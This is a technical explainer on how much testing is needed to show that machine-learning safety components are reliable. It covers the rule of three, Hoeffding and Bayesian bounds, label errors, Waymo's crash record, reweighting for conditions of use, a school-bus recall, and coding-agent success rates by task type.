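Pai's limit for the airfield-sign detector is 2 missed signs in 10,000. Developers have to check that the detector meets this limit by testing complete approaches to signs, and a short calculation gives the number of approaches they need. For the strictest safety targets, the same calculation gives numbers too large for anyone to reach.

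### The rule of three

Suppose the component misses each sign with probability p, and the approaches are independent. The chance of n approaches without a miss is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the component misses at most 2 signs in 10,000, developers need 15,000 approaches without a single miss, or 7,500 flights with two signs each. Here is the same calculation for other targets from earlier examples:

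| Target | Failure-free experience needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 400 stuck vehicles missed at the level crossing | 1,200 stuck vehicles |
| 2 in 10,000 airfield signs missed | 15,000 approaches |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour for the freight train's obstacle detector | 30 million hours |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour for a catastrophic failure of an aircraft | 3 billion hours |

One aircraft flying continuously would take about 340,000 years to accumulate three billion hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century. Even the requirement in the first row would take a long time to meet in service. A vehicle gets stuck at that crossing once every 500 hours, so one vehicle operating continuously would take 68 years to get stuck there 1,200 times.

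The 95% means that a component with a true miss rate above 2 in 10,000 would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through 15,000 approaches without a miss. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the component meets the limit, because that also depends on how likely the component was to meet it before the test. The result holds only if the approaches are independent and resemble future use.

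### When the test finds a failure

A single miss raises the limit by more than half. For rare failures, analysts can replace the 3 in the rule of three with a larger number taken from the Poisson distribution:

| Misses observed | Number to divide by n | Upper limit after 15,000 approaches | Approaches needed to show 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.0 in 10,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 3.2 in 10,000 | 23,700 |
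| 2 | 6.30 | 4.2 in 10,000 | 31,500 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 11.3 in 10,000 | 84,800 |

A good component can easily fail the shortest test. A detector with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000 signs is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 15,000 approaches without a miss. It has about a 75% chance of passing a test that allows ten misses in 84,800 approaches. Developers who want to use the shortest test therefore need a component much better than the target. A detector that misses 2 signs in 100,000 has a 74% chance of passing that test.

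Before a test starts, developers also have to fix its length and the number of misses they will accept. Suppose a team trains 20 networks that each miss exactly 2 signs in 10,000, tests each on its own 15,000 approaches, and keeps any that passes. Each network has a 5% chance of passing, so there is a 64% chance that at least one does. If a team retrains a network after a miss, the new network may make different mistakes, so the approaches that the old one completed don't count towards the new one's total.

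### Hoeffding's inequality

The rule of three approximates the exact binomial limit, which applies when every trial either succeeds or fails. Pai used a more general tool, Hoeffding's inequality, which covers the average of any independent quantities between 0 and 1:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the tolerance, the largest acceptable difference between the test result and the true rate, and δ is the highest acceptable chance that the difference is larger than ε. Pai allowed the network to miss up to 12.4% of images in use and 10% in the test, and took half the gap, 0.012, as the tolerance. With δ = 0.001, the formula gives a test size of 26,393 independent images.

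Those images would test only the network's miss rate per image, not the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000. Pai set δ to 0.001 to be in proportion to the safety target, but δ is the chance of drawing a misleading set of test images, which is not directly related to the chance of missing a sign.

Both tools can answer both questions, at very different cost:

| What the test should show | Binomial | Hoeffding |
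|---|---|---|
| The miss rate per image, near 10%, is within 0.012 of the test result (δ = 0.001) | About 7,000 images | 26,393 images |
| At most 2 signs in 10,000 missed, after a test with no misses (95% confidence) | 15,000 signs | 37 million signs |

The second row uses the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, with ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2/δ). For 15,000 approaches without a miss, it gives an upper limit of 1 in 100, 50 times the binomial limit.

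The difference comes from how much a test result can vary by chance. For a failure probability p, the variance of a single trial is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 0.1 but only 0.0002 when p is 2 in 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible p, so it is based on the largest possible variance, 0.25. This increases the number of trials required only a little when errors are common, but greatly when they are rare. Making the target ten times as strict requires ten times as many failure-free trials under the rule of three, but a hundred times as many trials under Hoeffding's inequality. The binomial limit is therefore the better choice for counting rare failures. Hoeffding's inequality is useful for scores that can take intermediate values, such as how well a predicted box overlaps a sign.

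### Bounds that use the training data

Both calculations assume that the developers finished the network before they saw the test data. The same formula can't set the size of the training set, although Pai suggests it could, because training adjusts the network to do well on those images. A network that had memorised all 26,393 training images would make no errors on them but could still fail on half of all new images.

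A bound that uses training data has to hold for every network that training could have produced. Kaindl and Kramer give the general form:

true error ≤ training error + a term for the model's complexity

In the simplest version, the complexity term depends on the number M of possible networks:

√((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

A small network with a million parameters, each stored as 32 binary digits, can take 2^32,000,000 forms, so ln M is about 22 million. With a million training images, the complexity term is 3.3. The bound on the true error is then over 300%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take 1.1 billion images. A sharper formula applies to networks that make no training errors, but showing a miss rate of 2 in 10,000 with it would still take about 110 billion images.

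The bound is so loose because it gives equal weight to every possible network, including those that only memorise, even though training often produces one that works well on new images. Kaindl and Kramer reported that two classic measures of complexity, the VC dimension and the Rademacher penalty, fail for deep networks for this reason. Newer bounds use the fact that developers can often compress a trained network. If the million-parameter network still worked after compression to 100,000 bits, the complexity term would fall from 3.3 to 0.19. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) used heavy compression to obtain the first bounds for large language models that beat random guessing. This was progress in theory, but a safety target is many orders of magnitude stricter.

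Kaindl and Kramer suggested using complexity measures to choose between candidate models, since some measures rank models correctly even when the bound is far too high. However, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024), from a research project for EASA, warns that some measures based on the size of a network's parameters correlate negatively with performance on new data. A developer who relied on one of those would tend to pick the worse model. A fresh test set is simpler and far more informative for verifying a finished component.

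### The limits of 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing would take impractically long to show that life-critical software fails rarely enough. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that developers find and fix, would still require too much testing. Combining several programs would help if they failed independently, but no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates.

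Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Suppose an assessor starts with no preference among possible failure rates and then sees a program run for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

After 10,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of completing another 10,000 without failure. Its chance of completing a billion is about 1 in 100,000. An assessor who wants to be confident that it will run for a billion hours without failure therefore has to observe about a billion failure-free hours, unless they were already confident before observing any.

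In *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) complained that this result was still not widely known. Ladkin put the practical limit of testing at faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 copies of a program could complete in about four months. Showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take 10,000 times as long.

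Rarer faults matter because a program can have many of them. Ladkin cites a 1984 study of IBM software by Edward Adams, in which a third of the reports concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months of operation, or about 44 million hours. Testing a single copy would probably not find such a fault, but a program with 1,000 faults at that rate would fail about once every 44,000 hours.

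### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can make up for limited testing with other evidence, but ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a prior distribution that few people could justify, because it must cover how likely the assessor considers every possible failure rate before the test. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed a more cautious approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. It grew into a family of methods called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor makes only one or two statements and the analysis uses the least favourable prior distribution that fits them.

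For the sign detector, suppose an assessor has confidence θ, before any testing, that the component misses at most 1 sign in 100,000. The least favourable assumption is that a good component misses exactly that many and a bad one misses only just over 2 in 10,000, because a worse component would be easier to expose. After n approaches without a miss, the assessor's confidence that the component meets the limit is at least

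θ(1 − a)^n / (θ(1 − a)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n)

where a is 1 in 100,000 and b is 2 in 10,000. The number of approaches needed to reach 95% confidence depends heavily on θ:

| Confidence before testing | Failure-free approaches needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27,100 |
| 50% | 15,500 |
| 80% | 8,200 |
| 90% | 3,900 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is already 90% confident that the failure probability is low enough needs about a quarter of the 15,000 approaches that the rule of three requires, while one who starts at 50% needs about the full number. Nearly all of the reduction therefore comes from the prior belief. The two methods' 95% figures differ in meaning, since the Bayesian figure is a degree of belief and the rule of three's figure describes the test.

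So the assessor has to justify the 90%. Ladkin had disputed that anyone could do this for very low failure rates in conventional software. The best published results he knew of came from the company Praxis, whose 100,000-line smart card program had 0.04 defects per 1,000 lines, or about four in total. That makes it hard to defend strong confidence, before any testing, that a program is nearly perfect.

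The difficulty is greater for a trained model with known mistakes. Its developers might base the prior belief on nine of their last ten detectors having missed fewer than 1 sign in 100,000, but showing that for a single detector would take 300,000 failure-free approaches, far more than the test the prior belief was meant to shorten. Conservative Bayesian inference is better suited to a component that already has a long service record and has changed only slightly, provided the assessor can explain why the change didn't matter.

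### Wrong labels

A test can't measure a miss rate much lower than the error rate of its labels. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the approaches labelled "no-entry sign" shows a different sign. In a test of 15,000 approaches, a perfect detector would appear to miss 15 signs, or 10 in 10,000, which is five times the limit. Subtracting the expected 15 solves the problem only if the developers know the label error rate very precisely, because the limit allows so few real misses.

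Standard test sets have far more label errors than that. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited ten widely used test sets and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. They estimated at least 6% for the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs long used to compare image classifiers. Language-model tests contain errors too. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues had experts recheck questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, and estimated that about 6.5% contained errors.

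Developers can recheck every case in which the model and the label disagree, which takes little work when there are only a few. This removes false failures but can't reveal cases where the model and the label agree but are both wrong. Suppose the people labelling the airfield video overlooked 15 signs because snow or shadow hid them. If the detector also missed three of these, the test would record no misses instead of three. Counting those three would raise the upper limit from 2 to about 5 in 10,000. The hidden misses are likely to be in the hardest conditions, since the same snow can hide a sign from both a person and a network. Developers can reduce the problem by taking labels from a source that doesn't depend on the image, such as a surveyed map of the airfield's signs.

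### 275 million miles

Cars face the same arithmetic on public roads. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans were dying in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

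without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would have needed twelve and a half years. Showing a smaller advantage takes much longer. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating that cars with a death rate 20% below the human one really are better, a company would need about 11 billion miles.

As these figures suggested, companies still cannot settle the question by test driving before release. But they released their cars anyway, and the largest robotaxi service has now driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

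### The robotaxi record

By the end of June 2026, cars operated by Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Reduction (95% interval) |
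|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.011 (0.002 to 0.032) | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 82% (79% to 85%) |

The counts were calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals here use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates, and ignore any uncertainty in the human figures. The interval for serious crashes is the widest because it is based on only three events.

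The advantage varies greatly by type of crash. These are the main types that caused an injury:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
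| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Almost half of Waymo's crashes are rear-end crashes, and in most of these a human driver probably ran into the robotaxi. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Some of the crashes in which a robotaxi was hit may still involve a failure of the robotaxi, such as braking for something that isn't there, but crash counts alone can't show how many.

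### Who the human drivers are

The comparison group includes everyone who drives in those areas, including drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo uses police records for ordinary streets, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The result compares the robotaxis with current traffic rather than with a sober, attentive driver in a new car, who would have fewer crashes than average.

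Waymo also raises the human figure for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.8, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The correction has a larger effect on the number of crashes prevented. In September 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. Without the correction, the number is about 510. Waymo does not apply this correction to the figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries.

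Teoh and two colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, dealt with unreported crashes differently. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in 22% of them. According to Carrier Management (2026), 64 of these involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports that this is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

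The same Poisson method, applied to 64 crashes, gives a 95% interval of 60% to 76% for the reduction. The interval accounts only for chance, and the researchers acknowledge that their judgements were subjective. If they had judged twice as many Waymo incidents to be reportable, the reduction would have been 37%. The study supports the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less often, but the size of the reduction is less certain than the interval suggests.

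The crash reduction also varies by city. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the robotaxis did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, though on a small sample. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and count different crashes. Teoh and colleagues also compared the robotaxis with drivers across the whole urban area, without giving extra weight to the busy districts where robotaxis work.

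The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that robotaxis also often drive empty, so fewer people can get hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82%. This is a good answer for crashes in general, but empty seats could still explain part of the reduction in serious injuries.

### Which failure rates the record limits

The data put Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes on city streets below about 0.03 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. They also put its true rates of injury and airbag crashes within about 25% of the measured rates.

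Waymo's results do not yet answer Kalra and Paddock's question. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths, and its results combine deaths with serious injuries. The upper limit on its fatal crash rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of the three serious crashes was fatal, and 2.9 if all three were. The lower figure is roughly the human death rate in the RAND calculation, although that rate counts deaths rather than fatal crashes and includes freeways. Even a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have only a 55% chance of covering 271 million miles without a death.

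The record leaves some driving conditions untested. The cities in the data have little snow, and the data leave out freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The figures also can't be applied to other companies, most of which publish little or no mileage.

An aviation target requires even more testing or service. At an assumed average of 15 miles per hour, 271 million miles takes about 18 million hours. If a given kind of failure never occurred in that time, the upper limit on its rate would be about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than 100 times the limit for a catastrophic aircraft failure.

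The record also covers whole cars, including their maps, brakes and the staff who advise them remotely, so it gives no failure rate for the pedestrian detector or any other learned component. Waymo combines results from every version of its software. Using road data alone, the company would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that a new version has fewer such crashes than human drivers, and about 270 million to show that it is no worse than the fleet's own record so far.

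## When test data do not match the conditions of use

Waymo's record comes from cities with little snow, so it is poor evidence about driving in snow. Any measured error rate has the same limitation, because it depends on the mix of conditions in the test or service record. Developers can recalculate the overall rate for a new place if they know the error rate in each condition and how common each condition will be there, but both are often hard to obtain.

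### From one mix of conditions to another

Suppose a model errs on 0.1% of clear images and 5% of foggy ones. In a test set with 10% foggy images, its error rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

At a harbour where 40% of images are foggy, the same model's error rate is

0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.06%

A model that must keep its error rate below 1% would therefore pass the test and fail at the harbour. The correction, called reweighting, is simple arithmetic, but it needs enough test images in each condition. If the 5% error rate in fog came from 50 errors in 1,000 images, the true rate could plausibly be between 3.7% and 6.5%. Fog alone would then contribute between 1.5 and 2.6 percentage points to the error rate at the harbour.

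A test set doesn't have to match the harbour's mix of conditions, as long as the developers reweight the results. For a fixed number of images, the estimate would be most precise if about 82% of them were foggy, because most of the uncertainty is about fog.

The developers also have to estimate the operational profile, which here is the share of foggy images. They can sort a random sample of harbour images into clear and foggy without labelling every object. If 400 of 1,000 images are foggy, the usual formula gives a range of 37% to 43%. But the formula assumes the images are independent, and a thousand images from one week in January would not give a reliable estimate for the rest of the year.

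Reweighting also assumes that fog at the harbour is like fog in the test set. Suppose the model errs on 2% of images in light fog and 17% in dense fog, and a fifth of the foggy test images show dense fog. The error rate across all foggy test images is then the measured 5%. If half of the foggy images at the harbour show dense fog, the error rate in fog is 9.5%, and the overall rate is 3.9% instead of 2.06%. Finer categories reduce this problem, but each one needs its own test images.

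### A reliability estimate built from cells

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) takes this subdivision much further. It divides all possible inputs into small cells and applies Burton's sum over conditions, treating each cell as one condition.

Their first example is a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1. A model has to assign each point to one of two classes, which could represent red and green traffic lights. The method has four steps:

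1. Divide the square into cells small enough that all points in a cell should have the same correct label. The closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so Dong and colleagues made each cell 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell. A technique called kernel density estimation spreads the weight of each recorded point over its surroundings, then adds up the weights. This gives even cells with no recorded points a probability.
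3. Estimate the model's error rate in each cell by giving it random points from the cell and counting wrong answers.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add the products. The uncertainties in both numbers also give an upper limit on the result.

For example, if a cell has a probability of 0.000032 and the model errs on 30 of 1,000 random points in it, the cell adds about 1 in a million to the failure probability.

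Step 3 needs a correct label for each cell. If all the labelled data in a cell share one label, Dong and colleagues use that label. If the labels differ, they cautiously assume that the model is always wrong there. If the cell is empty, they use the model's most frequent answer there. A model that is wrong about every point in an empty cell can therefore get an error rate of zero for it. A data set of 10,000 points would leave at least 52,500 of the 62,500 cells empty.

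In the Siemens example, the plain average of the cells' error rates was 0.30%. Weighting them by how often each cell occurs raised the average to 0.49%, because many points fell near the boundary between the classes, where the model made most of its mistakes. The published upper limit is also 0.49% after rounding, but the paper's formula and printed variance would give 0.88%.

The model's error rate on an ordinary test set was 1.8%, nearly four times the method's estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its answer. But the method assumes that the collected data represent actual use. If they do, the ordinary test estimates the failure probability directly, and robustness can't explain such a large gap. Unless the test set was very small, the method probably missed errors, perhaps in empty cells. An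 assessor who trusted the lower figure could approve a model that fails much more often than estimated.

### Too many cells to count

The full calculation is impossible for images. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. Even dividing the range of each number in half would create 2^196,608 cells, a number with more than 59,000 digits.

Dong and colleagues therefore use a neural network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, and use those numbers to estimate how common different images are. They then choose a limited number of images at random, test the model on slightly altered versions of each, and calculate a weighted average of the error rates. This makes the calculation feasible, but small pixel changes don't turn a clear image into a realistic foggy one, so if the collected data contain no fog, the estimate doesn't account for the model's errors in fog.

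Dong and colleagues applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines. Its detector had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage. They used a fault tree to trace how a misclassification could bring the vehicle too close to the equipment. To simplify the calculation, they removed images with more than one label, although a real inspection vehicle may often see several objects at once.

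Dong and colleagues also tested a real ground vehicle that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. For both the underwater detector and the ground vehicle, they compared normal training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes. Adversarial training lowered the underwater detector's estimated failure probability. For the ground vehicle, it reduced a standard accuracy score from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the model less reliable overall.

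Dong and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties with the method. Training data often contain equal numbers of each kind of object, however common each kind is in use. Nobody knows exactly how small a cell has to be, and the vote in empty cells fails wherever the model is worse than random guessing. The calculation also treats the estimates for different cells as independent, which they say is hard to justify. It covers only classification, so an object found too late or in the wrong place needs a separate analysis. They also had no good safety target for the underwater vehicle, because they lacked data on how often human divers and remote operators make mistakes.

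The formula is sound, and the method is useful for finding which common conditions cause most failures. For a component with a few numerical inputs and plenty of data, it could also give a reasonable failure probability. For a camera, the result depends so heavily on the compression and the choice of images that developers should check it against a new test in the actual conditions of use.

### Conditions that nobody has listed

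If a list of weather conditions contains only clear, rain, fog and snow, whoever sorts the images will probably put wildfire smoke under fog and give it the error rate for fog. Other conditions may be missing from both the list and the data, and a weighted sum leaves them out.

Statistics can sometimes estimate how common unseen conditions are, even though it can't identify them. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The estimate is

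share of future cases that will be of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total cases seen

Suppose a railway has recorded 500 obstacles on its tracks:

| How often the railway has seen this kind | Number of kinds | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Once (such as a sofa) | 10 | 10 |
| Twice | 5 | 10 |
| More often (such as deer and fallen branches) | 15 | 480 |

The estimate is 10 ÷ 500, so about 1 in 50 future obstacles will be of a kind not in the records. If we remove one of the 500 recorded obstacles at random, the chance that its kind doesn't appear among the other 499 is exactly 10 in 500. The next obstacle has nearly the same chance of being a kind not found among the 500 already recorded.

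If a detector misses 0.1% of familiar obstacles, and about 2% of obstacles are of kinds new to the railway, its overall miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.1%, depending on how many of the new ones it misses. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the new kinds. The 2% is a rough estimate, and because of chance variation, the true share could be anywhere from near zero to about 4%.

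The estimate also depends on how people categorise the obstacles. If they record every animal as "animal", a first encounter with a camel doesn't count as new. If they record the exact size and colour of each branch, nearly every obstacle is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. Clustering is also a problem, because twenty sheep from one flock look like twenty separate sightings.

Above all, the estimate assumes that future obstacles come from the same population as past ones. If a company starts renting out electric scooters near the line, people may begin leaving them on the tracks. The 500 old records predate the scooters, so the estimate stays at 2% however many appear. The same problem arises if the railway uses its records to approve trains for another country, where the obstacles may differ. Developers can watch for unfamiliar inputs, but only once the component is in use.

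### What the records leave out

Even in familiar conditions, service records may lack details that an assessor needs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines one such gap. It considers a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous movement (a miss). Some records give the type of each failure, while others give only the total.

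The study is mathematical and uses no data from real vehicles. It extends conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable assumptions that fit an assessor's beliefs. In the example, the assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor fails on at most about 1 in 9 billion classifications, and needs 95% confidence in a somewhat looser limit.

As long as the monitor doesn't fail, the missing detail makes no difference. But suppose it completes about 900 billion classifications, which is just enough to reach 95% confidence, and then fails once. The number of further failure-free classifications needed to restore that confidence depends on the record and on the assessor's beliefs:

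| What the record shows | Belief about good monitors | Further classifications needed |
|---|---|---|
| One failure of unknown kind | Either belief below | About 10 billion |
| One failure of known kind | Each kind of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵ | About 10 trillion |
| One failure of known kind | A good monitor might never fail in one of the two ways | No number is enough |

A fleet of 3,000 cars, each making ten classifications a second around the clock, would take about four days to make 10 billion classifications and more than ten years to make 10 trillion.

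The vaguer record leads to the more favourable result because it doesn't show whether the failure was a miss or a false alarm. Suppose the assessor can't rule out that good monitors fail only by giving false alarms. If the record then shows a miss, the monitor can't be one of the good ones, and no later success changes that. If the record shows only "one failure", that failure might have been a false alarm, which a good monitor could also give.

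Salako and Muhammad conclude that even the most conservative calculation from the available data can give a dangerously optimistic result, because it does not account for what the data leave out. They propose repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failure kinds and using the lowest confidence. For two unlabelled failures, an assessor would repeat it for two false alarms, two misses, and one of each.

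The general warning is convincing, but the numbers depend on extreme assumptions. Few engineers would believe that a good monitor can never miss a danger, and nobody could measure a minimum failure probability of 10⁻¹⁵. Salako and Muhammad describe their targets as illustrative and don't convert them into accidents per hour. They also assume that each failure is labelled correctly. Correct labelling is difficult when the monitor intervenes, because after the car has braked, someone has to simulate what would have happened if it hadn't.

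In the same analysis, if successive classifications may not be independent, a growing number of successes first raises the assessor's confidence and then lowers it towards zero. This is because a very long run without failure may just mean that the car stayed in easy conditions, and this explanation eventually becomes the more probable one in the calculation.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

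Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to periods between significant software updates. A retrained model has different parameters and can make different mistakes, so strictly speaking it is a new component without a service record.

An update can make a car more dangerous even if it reduces its detector's total errors. Suppose the old version of the detector gets 100 of 10,000 test images wrong and the new version gets 80 wrong, having corrected 50 of the old errors and introduced 30 others. The corrected errors might be misplaced traffic cones, while the new ones are missed pedestrians.

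If assessors discarded all earlier evidence after each change, a company that updates its software every month would never build up a long record and might hesitate to correct known faults. Salako and Muhammad cite several methods for using evidence from before a change, provided the assessor has reason to believe the new version is at least as good as the old one.

For example, suppose 300,000 approaches have shown that an airfield-sign detector misses no more than 1 sign in 100,000. After retraining, the assessor is 90% confident that it is still that good, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it now misses 1 in 1,000. Because of the old record, the assessor would need only about 2,400 new approaches without a miss, rather than another 300,000, to lower that chance to 1%.

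The saving is smaller if the possible deterioration is smaller. If the worse version would miss 2 signs in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the same reduction in doubt takes about 240,000 approaches. A short test after an update can therefore rule out a large deterioration but not a small one. The initial 90% also needs more support than a company's belief that its update is an improvement.

Developers can gather some of that support by running both versions on the same recorded images. If the versions' answers differ on only 2,000 of a million images, people can check those 2,000 by hand, which is much less work than labelling the full million. This comparison won't reveal errors that both versions make, and recordings can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the new version's decisions. A gradual release, starting with a few cars, limits the harm while the company collects this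 evidence.

An update often changes only one part of the software, but the existing record for the other parts is no longer reliable evidence if they respond badly to the new part's output, as happened in Waymo's cars in 2025.

### The stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In late 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator.

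The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The new predictions could cause a car waiting for a school bus to classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drive on, which had not happened before the update.

The release was in wide use by mid-September, and the first known case happened on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. The company corrected the software between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

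The problem barely showed in the fleet's average. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported Waymo's claim that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. The cars were then driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, and the citations covered about seven weeks, so there was roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. None of these cases appeared in the crash statistics, because nobody was hit.

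This failure should be measured per encounter with a stopped school bus rather than per mile, because it can occur only during such an encounter. The recall report doesn't include the number of encounters. The 12 citations represent a failure rate of at least 1 in 100 if the cars met 1,200 stopped buses in those seven weeks, or at least 1 in 1,000 if they met 12,000. These rates are minimums because some failures led to no citation. A car that drove mostly near schools during the morning pickup would have failed far more often per mile than the fleet average.

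Waymo believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the incidents continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A record that listed each incident only as "passed a school bus" would not distinguish this human error from the earlier software fault, although they need different remedies.

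In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The number of stopped buses that the cars handled correctly would be better evidence than the number of months without a citation.

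### Agents and their tasks

An AI agent's conditions of use include the type of task, which can greatly affect how often it succeeds. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents were affecting the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

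Suppose one team gives its agents 80% monitoring tasks and 20% coding tasks, while another does the reverse. At OpenAI's rates, the first team would see

0.8 × 79% + 0.2 × 25% = 68%

of its tasks succeed, and the second would see 36%. Neither figure would help the other team much, although both use the same agents.

The agents also succeeded less often on longer tasks. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March, they had completed 23% and 13%. Grouping tasks by length makes the comparison over time fairer, but the types of task within each group may have changed. If a team moved from mostly coding to mostly monitoring, its success rate would rise from 36% to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

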